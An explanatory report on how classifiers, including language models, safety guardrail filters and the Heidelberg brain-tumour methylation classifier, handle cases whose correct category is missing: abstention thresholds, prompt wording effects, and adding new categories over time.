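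Accuracy fell more than three times as far in business ethics as in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a mathematics problem first and then see that no option matches, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options. A developer could try to imitate the first approach by asking the model to describe a case in its own words before it sees the list.

Some of the fall may come from faulty questions. For example, if the correct answer is "a fetus" and it is removed, "an embryo" is close enough that anyone might choose it. The researchers used a language model to exclude such questions, but its judgments matched people's on only 72% of a sample.

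After extra training on questions with a "none of the above" option, a small Llama model chose that option correctly 58% of the time, up from 29%. But its accuracy fell from 64% to 55% on questions where another option was correct.

### Stating a penalty in the prompt

Chow's rule suggests an obvious remedy, which is to tell the model what a mistake costs. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each. The prompt offered 4 points for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. A model that maximises its score should answer only if its chance p of being right satisfies

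4p > penalty × (1 − p).

Penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 therefore correspond to thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. The table shows how often each of two models still chose a wrong option on questions it had always answered correctly when the right option was present.

| The instruction mentions | Penalty | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| That no option may be valid | 0.5 | 13.1% | 10.2% |
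| That no option may be valid | 1 | 12.8% | 9.1% |
| That no option may be valid | 2 | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| Only the penalty | 1 | 23.5% | 31.2% |

Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference, but telling the model that the list might contain no valid option cut errors by about half or more. The lack of response to the penalty is not necessarily a fault, because a model that was certain no option was right should abstain at any penalty. The comparison covers only questions with the right answer removed, so it cannot show whether the best instruction causes needless abstention.

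Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The scoring rule, taken from Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

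Larger models may respond more to the threshold t. Moon notes that four leading models in the earlier study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by abstaining on everything.

### Abstention caused by wording

An extra answer option can cause a model to abstain even when it has enough information to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose correct answer was either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

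When the researchers removed the option and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer. But guessing would get 50% right, so the models may have known the answer to only about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for a review, a classifier should abstain at 66% confidence anyway.

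Adding an "Unknown" option had little effect on ordinary four-option questions, including medical ones. A prompt that asks whether a program is malicious or harmless may therefore be more vulnerable to the added option than one that lists twenty malware families. However, the logic problems differed from the other questions in more than the number of options.

The wording of the option for inputs that fit no category also affects accuracy. In tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini got 48% of questions right when the correct option read "None of the above" and 38% when it read "Answer not found".

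### Missing information and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of abstention in language models, mostly covers questions that are unanswerable for reasons other than a missing category. Researchers at Meta tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions omitted a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Others rested on a false premise or had no agreed answer. The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from almost 100% on one dataset to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than small ones.

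Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two models with this training abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped models both with and without this training.

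The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models in the study are now old. The study's most relevant result for new categories is that, on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, models that answered more of the other questions correctly tended to abstain less.

### Results from 2026 models

Newer models still have trouble when the right option is missing. In the mathematics test, GPT-5 chose a wrong option for 10% of the questions it had reliably answered before, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 19%. Mathematics seems to be the easiest subject for this test. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13% in mathematics and 42% on questions from several subjects.

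Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ran both tests on eight models from 2026, using 194 questions about findings in Arctic research. Each question had four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The reported rates imply approximately these results for four of the models:

| Model | Right, option present | Wrong, option present | Abstained, option present | Abstained, option removed |
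|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points across the eight models, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable.

Astra's results are the most informative. When the right option was present, it answered 37% of the questions and got more than nine in ten of those right, so its many abstentions were mostly sensible. When that option was missing, its wrong answers rose from 3% to 26% of all questions.

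One weakness of the Arctic test is that language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them. Another is that the prompt offered only a general way to abstain. Kim and Jung's results suggest that a reply meaning "none of these is correct" might have produced a larger difference.

### Changing abstention with one example

A small amount of training can have a large effect. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained a model on a single problem, which asked for the price of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. They made two copies of the model and told one to abstain from unanswerable questions. The other copy attempted the problem without that instruction, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. After ten updates, they tested the trained copy without any instruction on 744 questions, some of which lacked necessary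 information.

| Qwen3-8B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 92% | 0% |
| With the instruction | 79% | 90% | 0% |
| After training on one problem | 86% | 89% | 2.6% |

The result depended on the problem. In a comparison using a smaller model, the payphone problem gave better overall accuracy than all six alternatives, two of which produced almost no gain. The benefit disappeared when the researchers restored the missing rate. The method needs no labels, so a developer could try it with little effort. However, the test questions lacked a premise rather than a category, so it is unknown whether the trained model would also reject an incomplete list of categories.

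### Safety filters with changeable lists

Companies use safety filters to check what people write to a chatbot and what it replies. Many filters have a fixed list of harms. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, note that operators can switch off Llama Guard's 14 categories but must retrain it for structural changes. Newer filters read the rules from the prompt. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) let operators narrow the built-in categories or add new ones while the filter is in use.

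These filters usually return either "safe" or "unsafe", so a harm that the rules omit gets the label "safe" and nobody reviews it. Similarly, an unfamiliar attack often gets the label "harmless".

A filter that accepts new rules may not follow them. *LPG* (2026) describes a version of the removal test in which researchers deleted only the rule a message had broken, so the right verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so only 36% of the time, although *DynaGuard* (2025) presents it as a filter for user-written rules and reports strong results on unseen rules. Reasoning helped here, unlike in AbstentionBench, perhaps because the model had a written rule to check.

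Piao and colleagues found the same weakness in image filters, which did well under the policy used in training but much worse under others. QwenGuard-7B, a specialised filter, scored 3.7 on spam, while a general model of the same size scored 23.

Tests on "new" categories need care. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that developers at the games company Roblox built and tested on 23 detailed categories, including scams and requests for donations. The table gives the F1 scores.

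| Filter | F1 |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 66.3% |
| WildGuard | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5% |
| Roblox Guard trained only on public data | 20.3% |

Nandwana and colleagues generated much of their filter's training data from a document defining all of Roblox's own categories, so those categories were not new to it. They nonetheless present the first result as evidence that the filter adapts to new taxonomies. The last row better indicates how this kind of filter handles unfamiliar categories, and the score there is far below the general model's.

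Training on more rules seems to help mainly with similar rules. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to the training data raised the score on a benchmark similar to that data from 64.8 to 70.3, but improved scores on two others only slightly. Some developers now keep the case fixed and change the rules, so that a filter cannot succeed by memorising which cases are harmful. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each training image with one policy that blocks it and one that allows it, and *AdaGuard* (2026) similarly alters permissions and exceptions in policies of up to 100 rules.

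### Choosing the wording and the threshold

Since stated penalties have so little effect, a developer should choose the wording by experiment and apply the threshold outside the model. Labelled cases make both possible:

1. Divide the labelled cases into three groups, for choosing the wording, setting the threshold and making a final check.
2. Prepare two versions of every case, one with the full list and one without the right category. Remove any broader or overlapping category that would also be correct.
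3. Write several prompts. At least one should say that the list may be incomplete and offer "none of these" as a reply, and another should ask for a description of the case before showing the list.
4. Run every prompt on both versions of the first group, and choose the prompt with the lowest average cost.
5. Keep that wording fixed. For each answer in the second group, open a new chat, ask the model whether the answer is correct and record the probability it gives to "yes". Use the labels to convert these probabilities into realistic ones, then choose a threshold by cost or by a certified limit on errors.
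6. Run the complete system once on the third group.

For step 4, let w be the share of wrong answers with the full list, a the share of needless abstentions and b the share of abstentions when the right category is missing. If π is the expected share of cases missing from the list and R is the cost of a review, the costs used earlier give an average of

(1 − π) × (100w + R × a) + π × [500 × (1 − b) + R × b].

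Two invented prompts show how the choice depends on reviewers, with π at 1%:

| Prompt | w | a | b | Cost if a review costs 5 | Cost if a review costs 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 2% | 40% | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| B | 4% | 16% | 85% | 5.5 | 12.2 |

The cautious prompt, B, is much better when reviewers have time, but slightly worse when their queue is full.

Moon's experiments support the separate threshold in step 5, within limits. With t at 0.5, the threshold let the small models answer 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the prompt with "I abstain" let them answer only 7%. With t at 0.75, 100 labelled questions were too few for one model to do better than abstaining on everything, but 200 were enough. Also with t at 0.75, a threshold set on one collection of trivia questions did worse than abstaining on everything when applied to another collection. All of Moon's questions had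 a right answer, so a developer who wants the threshold to catch missing categories needs to include the shortened lists when setting it.

Any change to the prompt, the model or the list of categories calls for a new check of how often the model abstains. Moon trained one model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and it answered 1% of questions when the threshold was 0.75. When the prompt also asked it to keep replies to a few words, it answered more than 93%.

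Removing a category from the list, such as the scar, only simulates a new category, because the model's training data already covered it. To test the model on a category as new as COVID-19 was in December 2019, the developer needs cases from categories that appeared after the training data end, and should leave those categories off the list. A newer model's training data may include them, so the developer needs more recent cases each time the model is replaced.

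## Reviewing abstained cases and adding categories

When a classifier abstains, someone has to work out what the case is. If similar cases keep arriving and fit no existing category, the taxonomy needs a new one, and the classifier needs retraining and a new threshold. Researchers in Heidelberg have done all of this with a brain tumour classifier. Several hospitals have also published what happened to the tumours it could not classify.

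### How the Heidelberg classifier scores a tumour

The classifier's input is DNA from a piece of tumour. Cells attach small chemical groups to their DNA, a process called methylation, which helps control which genes are active. The pattern of these marks depends on the kind of cell the tumour grew from and on changes the tumour has acquired since. A laboratory measures the marks with a chip. Version 11 of the classifier uses 10,000 of the measured sites, according to *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018). The classifier has 91 categories, 82 for tumour types and nine for kinds of non-tumour tissue.

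The model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote for a category. A further step converts the votes into calibrated scores, which estimate the probability of each category. Like softmax shares, these scores add up to 1, so they leave no probability for a tumour type that isn't among the categories.

Capper and colleagues recommend accepting a category only if it scores at least 0.9, so that the other 90 categories together score no more than 0.1. That figure is a compromise. On the reference tumours, a cut-off of 0.84 gave the highest value of the Youden index, which is

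sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Specificity alone was highest at a threshold of 0.96, and 0.9 lies midway between that and the threshold with the highest Youden index. The Youden index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas Chow's rule would compare the harm of a wrong diagnosis with the cost of further tests. All the reference tumours belonged to known types, so these figures don't show how a new type would score.

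The automatic report leaves out scores below 0.3, and later studies treat a tumour with no score above 0.3 as unmatched. Capper and colleagues usually accept a score between 0.84 and 0.9 if no other evidence contradicts it, and discard scores below 0.5. If a score falls between 0.5 and 0.84, they treat the category as a possibility to investigate. For example, if a tumour scores 0.75 for a type that often has a BRAF mutation, they would sequence the BRAF gene.

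Closely related categories form families, and a family's score is the sum of its members' scores. One glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, might score 0.6, 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for six subtypes. No subtype reaches the 0.9 threshold, but the family scores 0.93, so the classifier can report glioblastoma, the broader parent category that earlier sections recommended as a fallback.

### What the unmatched tumours were

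Three studies show how often version 11 fails to find a match. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues followed patients in Hamburg (*Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, 2024). Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues tested tumours from children across Sweden (*DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, 2022). Weber, Hench and colleagues used needle biopsies from Frankfurt that averaged one cubic millimetre (*Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches*, 2026).

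| Highest score | Hamburg, 1,481 patients | Sweden, 240 children | Frankfurt, 232 biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 or more | 82% | 78% | 62% |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | 13% | 17% | 29% |
| Below 0.3 | 5% | 5% | 9% |

Most of the unmatched tumours in Hamburg seem to have been poor samples of known types. The unmatched samples contained a smaller proportion of tumour cells than the matched ones, and a larger share came from patients who had already had radiotherapy, which alters the tissue. Pathologists diagnosed 22 of the 69 as glioblastoma, one of the best-known types. When Drexler and colleagues compared 23 unmatched gliomas with reference samples, five resembled healthy tissue and the other 18 were similar to a known tumour type.

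The Swedish study found more signs of missing categories. A specialist re-examined the unmatched tumours that contained plenty of tumour cells, without seeing the original diagnosis or the classifier's result. The 13 unmatched cases divide as follows:

| Cases | Likely reason for the missing match |
|---|---|
| 6 | Only 20–40% of the sample was tumour |
| 1 | A known type of ependymoma that was not in the taxonomy |
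| 1 | An ependymoma with a missing piece of chromosome 22, a variant the classifier probably does not recognise |
| 5 | Unusual tumours, probably of rare types that nobody had described |

Schepke and colleagues had already removed ten germ cell tumours from the study because version 11 had no category for them. They would have been the best available test of abstention, since they outnumber all the cases in the table that a missing category could explain.

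A diluted sample can also produce a confident wrong answer. For eight of the Swedish children, the classifier labelled the sample as healthy or reactive brain tissue with a score of at least 0.84, although scans had shown a tumour. Tumour cells made up between 15% and 50% of those samples. Abstention misses such errors because the score is high, but a pathologist who has seen the scan can catch them.

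The amount of tumour in a sample only roughly predicts whether the classifier will find a match. In the Frankfurt biopsies, 76% of samples with at least 53% cancer cells scored above 0.84, compared with 43% of the rest. But this split explained only about 7% of the variation, and Weber and colleagues regard their cut-offs as exploratory. A laboratory that attributed every low score to too few cancer cells would therefore overlook some new tumour types.

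A second classifier may not resolve an abstained case either. Weber and colleagues took five malignant gliomas that they could not classify and tried two other systems. One placed all five near glioblastoma. The other's top predictions were glioblastoma for two and three different families for the remaining three.

### Longer waits for patients

Hamburg's doctors took a median of 17 days after surgery to decide on treatment when the highest score was below 0.3, and 9 days when it was between 0.3 and 0.84. Among patients whose tumours looked like glioblastoma under the microscope, the consequences seemed to be serious:

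| Highest score | Median days until further treatment | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 38.5 | 12 months |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | 28 | 18 months |
| 0.84 or more | 29 | 16 months |

The groups that Drexler and colleagues compared differed in more than whether their tumours were matched, so the comparison cannot establish their conclusion that difficulty classifying a tumour harms the patient. Five of the 22 unmatched glioblastomas had regrown after earlier treatment, and patients with a recurrence usually have less time to live. Fewer of the unmatched tumours had the chromosome changes typical of glioblastoma, so some may have been a different disease. The time until the tumour grew again did not differ significantly between the groups.

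When the surgeon and the pathologist both suspect glioblastoma, the paper recommends planning treatment at once, without waiting for a match. This advice is sound even if the delay did not shorten anyone's life. Review then has a much smaller downside, because the patient no longer loses time to it.

### Four tumour types from one old label

For decades, pathologists used the label "primitive neuroectodermal tumour" for aggressive childhood brain tumours made of small, immature cells. In 2016, researchers examined the methylation of 323 of them. Galbraith and Snuderl (2022), in *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool*, report that 246 were other known types, such as medulloblastoma and ependymoma. The remaining 77 matched no known type but fell into four clusters. Each cluster had changes in a particular gene (FOXR2, CIC, MN1 or BCOR), and each became a new tumour type.

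Pathologists had put these 77 tumours in an existing category vague enough to hold them instead of abstaining, so no queue of unexplained cases built up. The label also obscured the results of treatment. When researchers re-examined an American trial of therapy for PNETs, they found that 71% of the tumours belonged to other types. Galbraith and Snuderl blame this for the trial's failure.

The official taxonomy changed slowly. The World Health Organization (WHO), which publishes the standard classification, dropped the term PNET in 2016. According to *Molecular analysis of pediatric CNS-PNET revealed nosologic heterogeneity and potent diagnostic markers*, the replacement category, "other CNS embryonal tumors", was also a mixture of tumor types. *FOXR2-activated CNS neuroblastoma* reports that the WHO recognised the FOXR2 type in 2021, five years after its discovery. During those five years,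 a classifier tied to the official list would have had no correct answer for patients with that type.

### From 91 categories to 184

The Heidelberg team put its classifier on a public website, where hospitals could upload their data and agree to share it. By October 2024 the site had analysed more than 160,000 profiles (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*). Many matched none of the 91 categories. The team regularly mapped the tumours so that similar ones lay close together, looked for clusters of unmatched tumours, and checked those clusters against gene sequencing, stained tissue and clinical records.

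This work led to version 12.8, which has 184 categories and 7,495 reference tumours and tissue samples. Only about 11% of the reference samples came from website users, but Sill and colleagues say the variety of those uploads helped reveal new types. Tumours in one of the new categories, which have altered ATRX genes, often carry gene fusions that existing drugs can target, so identifying one can lead directly to a treatment.

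The classifier did not gain 93 new diseases. Many of the additions divide an existing type more finely, including nine subclasses of a single type of ependymoma and eight of one group of medulloblastomas. Most of the finer subclasses do not yet affect treatment. Sill and colleagues therefore arrange the categories in four levels, from 184 subclasses up to broad superfamilies, and grade the evidence for each:

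| Grade | Evidence for the category |
|---|---|
| a | Identical to a type in the WHO's 2021 classification |
| b | One large study or several smaller ones, or a distinct part of a WHO type |
| c | One small study or a series of cases |
| d | A cluster on the map and nothing else |

Grade d is a useful compromise because it lets the classifier collect more examples of a suspected type while doctors know not to base treatment on it. cIMPACT-NOW, an international group that advises on brain tumour classification, recommends gathering molecular, microscopic and clinical evidence before treating a new cluster as a diagnosis.

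Version 12.8 named the right subclass for 95% of samples in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the classifier on reference samples left out of its training. That figure is partly circular because, for a grade d category, researchers used methylation to group the tumours, then measured how well a program recovered those groups from methylation. Capper and colleagues had already faced this problem with version 11, where no other method existed to check the answer for most subclasses.

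Patient outcomes provide more independent evidence. Pathologists in a German study had labelled 96 childhood tumours as high-grade, the more dangerous kind. Version 12.8 matched 22% of them to a lower-grade subclass with a score of at least 0.9. In earlier results from the same study, children whose tumours were reclassified as lower-grade in this way did better over a median follow-up of two and a half years.

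### How many old cases the new version resolved

Sill and colleagues report that 97,213 tumours in their database scored at least 0.7 with version 12.8, and that only 82% of them had reached that score with version 11. This comparison favours the new version because it leaves out any tumours that version 11 could classify but version 12.8 could not.

At least 24% of the roughly 17,500 newly matched tumours were matched to long-established types, mainly glioblastoma. For these, the classifier had needed more examples of existing types rather than new categories. The 82% also counts every confident answer from version 11, right or wrong, so it does not measure how many tumours of new types the old version missed.

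Outside studies found smaller gains on the hardest cases. Version 12.8 suggested a category for 46 of Hamburg's 69 unmatched tumours (the paper also gives a slightly lower figure), but only six scored above 0.84. In Sweden, version 12.5 raised the share of tumours scoring at least 0.84 from 78% to 87% and resolved five of the 13 unmatched cases. That left at most eight of the original 13 unmatched, but nine tumours scored below 0.3 with version 12.5, so at least one of them had scored higher with version 11 and was newly unmatched.

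The update did help some patients' doctors, though late. One Swedish child's tumour had returned three times despite intensive treatment, and version 11 could not identify it. Version 12.5 matched it with high confidence to a type defined by extra copies of PLAG-family genes.

The Swedish team kept the 0.84 cut-off for version 12.5 but acknowledged that nobody had fully investigated the best value for that version. Wenger and Carén (2022), in *Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas*, raised the same question, since the new version's official cut-off was 0.9 at every level. Sill and colleagues later computed the best cut-off for each subclass in version 12.8, and the highest was 0.77. So 0.84 looks cautious for known types, but these calculations again include no tumours from outside the taxonomy.

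Several of the developers co-founded a company that sells the classifier, so outside tests are especially valuable. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, applied version 12.8 to 75 brain tumours from children treated in Qatar:

| Level of category | Score of at least 0.9 | Score of at least 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Superfamily | 79% | 84% |
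| Subclass | 59% | 68% |

The category level at which the cut-off is applied matters more than the cut-off itself. Suppose version 11 gives a tumour a score of 0.95 for one category, and the next version splits that category into two subclasses, which score 0.60 and 0.35. Neither subclass reaches the cut-off, so the tumour now has no match at the subclass level, although the evidence is unchanged and the original category, now a family, still scores 0.95. An update that only splits categories can therefore raise the abstention rate.

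Moosa and colleagues also tested ten tumour-free brain tissue samples. The Heidelberg classifier either found no match or correctly suggested normal tissue. A classifier from the US National Institutes of Health confidently labelled three of the ten as low-grade glioma, which could have led to unnecessary cancer treatment. The NIH classifier had matched more of the real tumours than the Heidelberg one, 92% at the broadest level, so a higher match rate does not by itself make a classifier safer.

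### Algorithms that propose categories

The maps used in Heidelberg come from programs such as t-SNE, which plot tumours in two dimensions, without using labels, so that those with similar measurements end up close together. But reducing thousands of measurements to two dimensions distorts distances, and different settings can split one group or push two together. Someone still has to decide by eye which clusters to investigate.

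Clustering algorithms make that decision automatically. A common kind divides the cases into k groups and minimises

Σ (distance of each case from its group's centre)² + λ × k

The first term always favours more groups, because a case in a group of its own is at distance zero. The penalty λ prevents this. Suppose six abstained cases have values of 0, 1, 4, 5, 20 and 21 on a single measurement.

| Groups | Sum of squares | Total if λ is 10 | Total if λ is 20 |
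|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 449.5 | 459.5 | 469.5 |
| 0, 1, 4, 5 and 20, 21 | 17.5 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| 0, 1 and 4, 5 and 20, 21 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 61.5 |

The algorithm proposes three categories if λ is 10 and two if it is 20, and the six values don't determine which is right. Developers can hide the labels of known cases, cluster them together with the new ones, and choose the λ that best recovers the existing categories. The new categories will then be about as fine as the old ones. This helps little when the old taxonomy is uneven, with nine subclasses for one kind of ependymoma and a single category for many other tumours.

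More elaborate methods keep the labelled cases in their own categories and assign each unlabelled case to one of them or to a new group. These methods use what is known about the existing categories, but they fail if the network computes the same features for a new category as for a known one, as it did for dogs and cats. The brain tumour maps partly avoid this weakness. Weber and colleagues, for instance, based theirs on the 10,000 methylation sites that varied most between samples, whether or not those sites helped separate the known types.

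An algorithm of the kind in the table also assigns every case to a group, so a blurred scan or a diluted sample is counted as a case of a proposed disease. Other algorithms form a group only when enough cases closely resemble each other, and leave isolated cases ungrouped. They produce fewer false categories but cannot propose a category for a new disease until several patients have had it.

Sill and colleagues estimate that their database, which receives 1,236 tumours a month, needs an average of 2.9 years to collect ten new cases of a typical rare subclass, or about one case in every 4,300 tumours. Hamburg tested roughly 370 tumours a year, so it would see such a case about once every 12 years. Its doctors could hardly recognise a pattern on their own.

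Sill and colleagues conclude that few clearly distinct types probably remain undiscovered, based on the same analysis and because the number of new categories has levelled off. This argument is weaker than it looks because the estimate rests on 14 rare subclasses that were already known, and on a collection restricted to tumours that version 12.8 could match. A type ten times rarer would take 29 years to produce ten cases, and its first examples would be among the unmatched tumours that the collection leaves out.

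### Clusters that come from the laboratory

Cases can also resemble each other because the same machine processed them. Capper and colleagues describe an unmatched tumour, probably a cancer that had spread from elsewhere in the body, which appeared to have three striking genetic changes. A glioblastoma had the same three changes, and a tiny amount of its DNA had leaked into the other sample while technicians were preparing the chip. Several such accidents could look like a new disease with a shared genetic cause.

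Equipment changes affect far more samples. Sill and colleagues say that each new version of the measuring chip has required substantial work to keep results compatible. Researchers can check for such effects by colouring the map by how the laboratory handled each sample. Weber and colleagues found no clustering by amount of DNA. Moosa and colleagues found no clustering by whether the tissue had been frozen or preserved in wax, and scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of sample in nine patients who had both.

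A simple calculation can support the visual check. Suppose 20% of a hospital's unmatched cases come from a new scanner, but nine of the ten cases in a proposed cluster do. If the scanner had nothing to do with the cluster, the chance of nine or more would be

10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004.

The scanner is therefore almost certainly connected to the cluster, but it may not be the cause. For example, the new scanner might be in the children's ward, and the disease might affect only children. Scanning a few of the same patients on the old machine would settle the question.

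### Updating a taxonomy step by step

The Heidelberg experience suggests a procedure that developers of other classifiers could follow. Each step has its own way of failing.

1. **Record why each case was hard.** Reviewers should be able to choose "poor sample", "fits two categories", "rare known category" or "fits nothing", and add a description. Without the last option they will do what pathologists did with PNETs and pick the nearest old label. Asking a second reviewer to judge some cases without seeing the first answer, as in Sweden, reveals how often this happens.
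2. **Group similar cases.** The search should cover several organisations and go back years, because the first case of a new category looks like an oddity. If a hospital closes that case with a vague diagnosis and deletes the data, nobody can connect it with the second. Running the search again whenever a "fits nothing" case arrives makes an early match more likely.
3. **Find evidence that played no part in forming the group.** For a tumour this could be a gene change or a different response to treatment. For malware it could be a shared control server, and for a legal issue a remedy that existing categories do not offer. The evidence should come from a separate test. The Heidelberg chip also measures missing and extra pieces of chromosome, but a contaminated sample would distort those results along with the methylation.
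4. **Relabel old cases.** Reviewers naturally start with cases on which the classifier abstained. But it will have given others a confident wrong name, and if those stay in the training data, the next version will learn to repeat the mistake. Searching the answered cases for close neighbours of the new group can find many of them.
5. **Retrain, and run both versions on the same cases.** Overall accuracy can improve while some cases get worse, like the Swedish tumour that lost its match. Developers need to list the cases whose answer changed and have someone examine them.
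6. **Set the threshold again.** As with the first threshold, this takes separate calibration cases and a few withheld categories. Cases that helped to define the new categories are no longer suitable.

Every update also makes earlier results harder to compare with later ones. A fall in the abstention rate may mean that the new categories work, that the threshold is looser, or that fewer unusual cases are arriving, so an operator who uses that rate as an alarm needs a new baseline. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* warns of the same problem for single patients: when a later analysis gives a different result, the cause may be a change in the taxonomy rather than in the tumour.

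cIMPACT-NOW asks laboratories to report the classifier's version, the score and the level of the match, as Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues (2025), in *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*, explain. A doctor can then see that a score of 0.87 for a subclass came with 0.94 for its family, and that the two results support different conclusions. Laboratories can go further by keeping the original measurements. Schepke and colleagues were able to run all 240 tumours through version 12.5 because they still had the data, and any change in those results had to come from the classifier.
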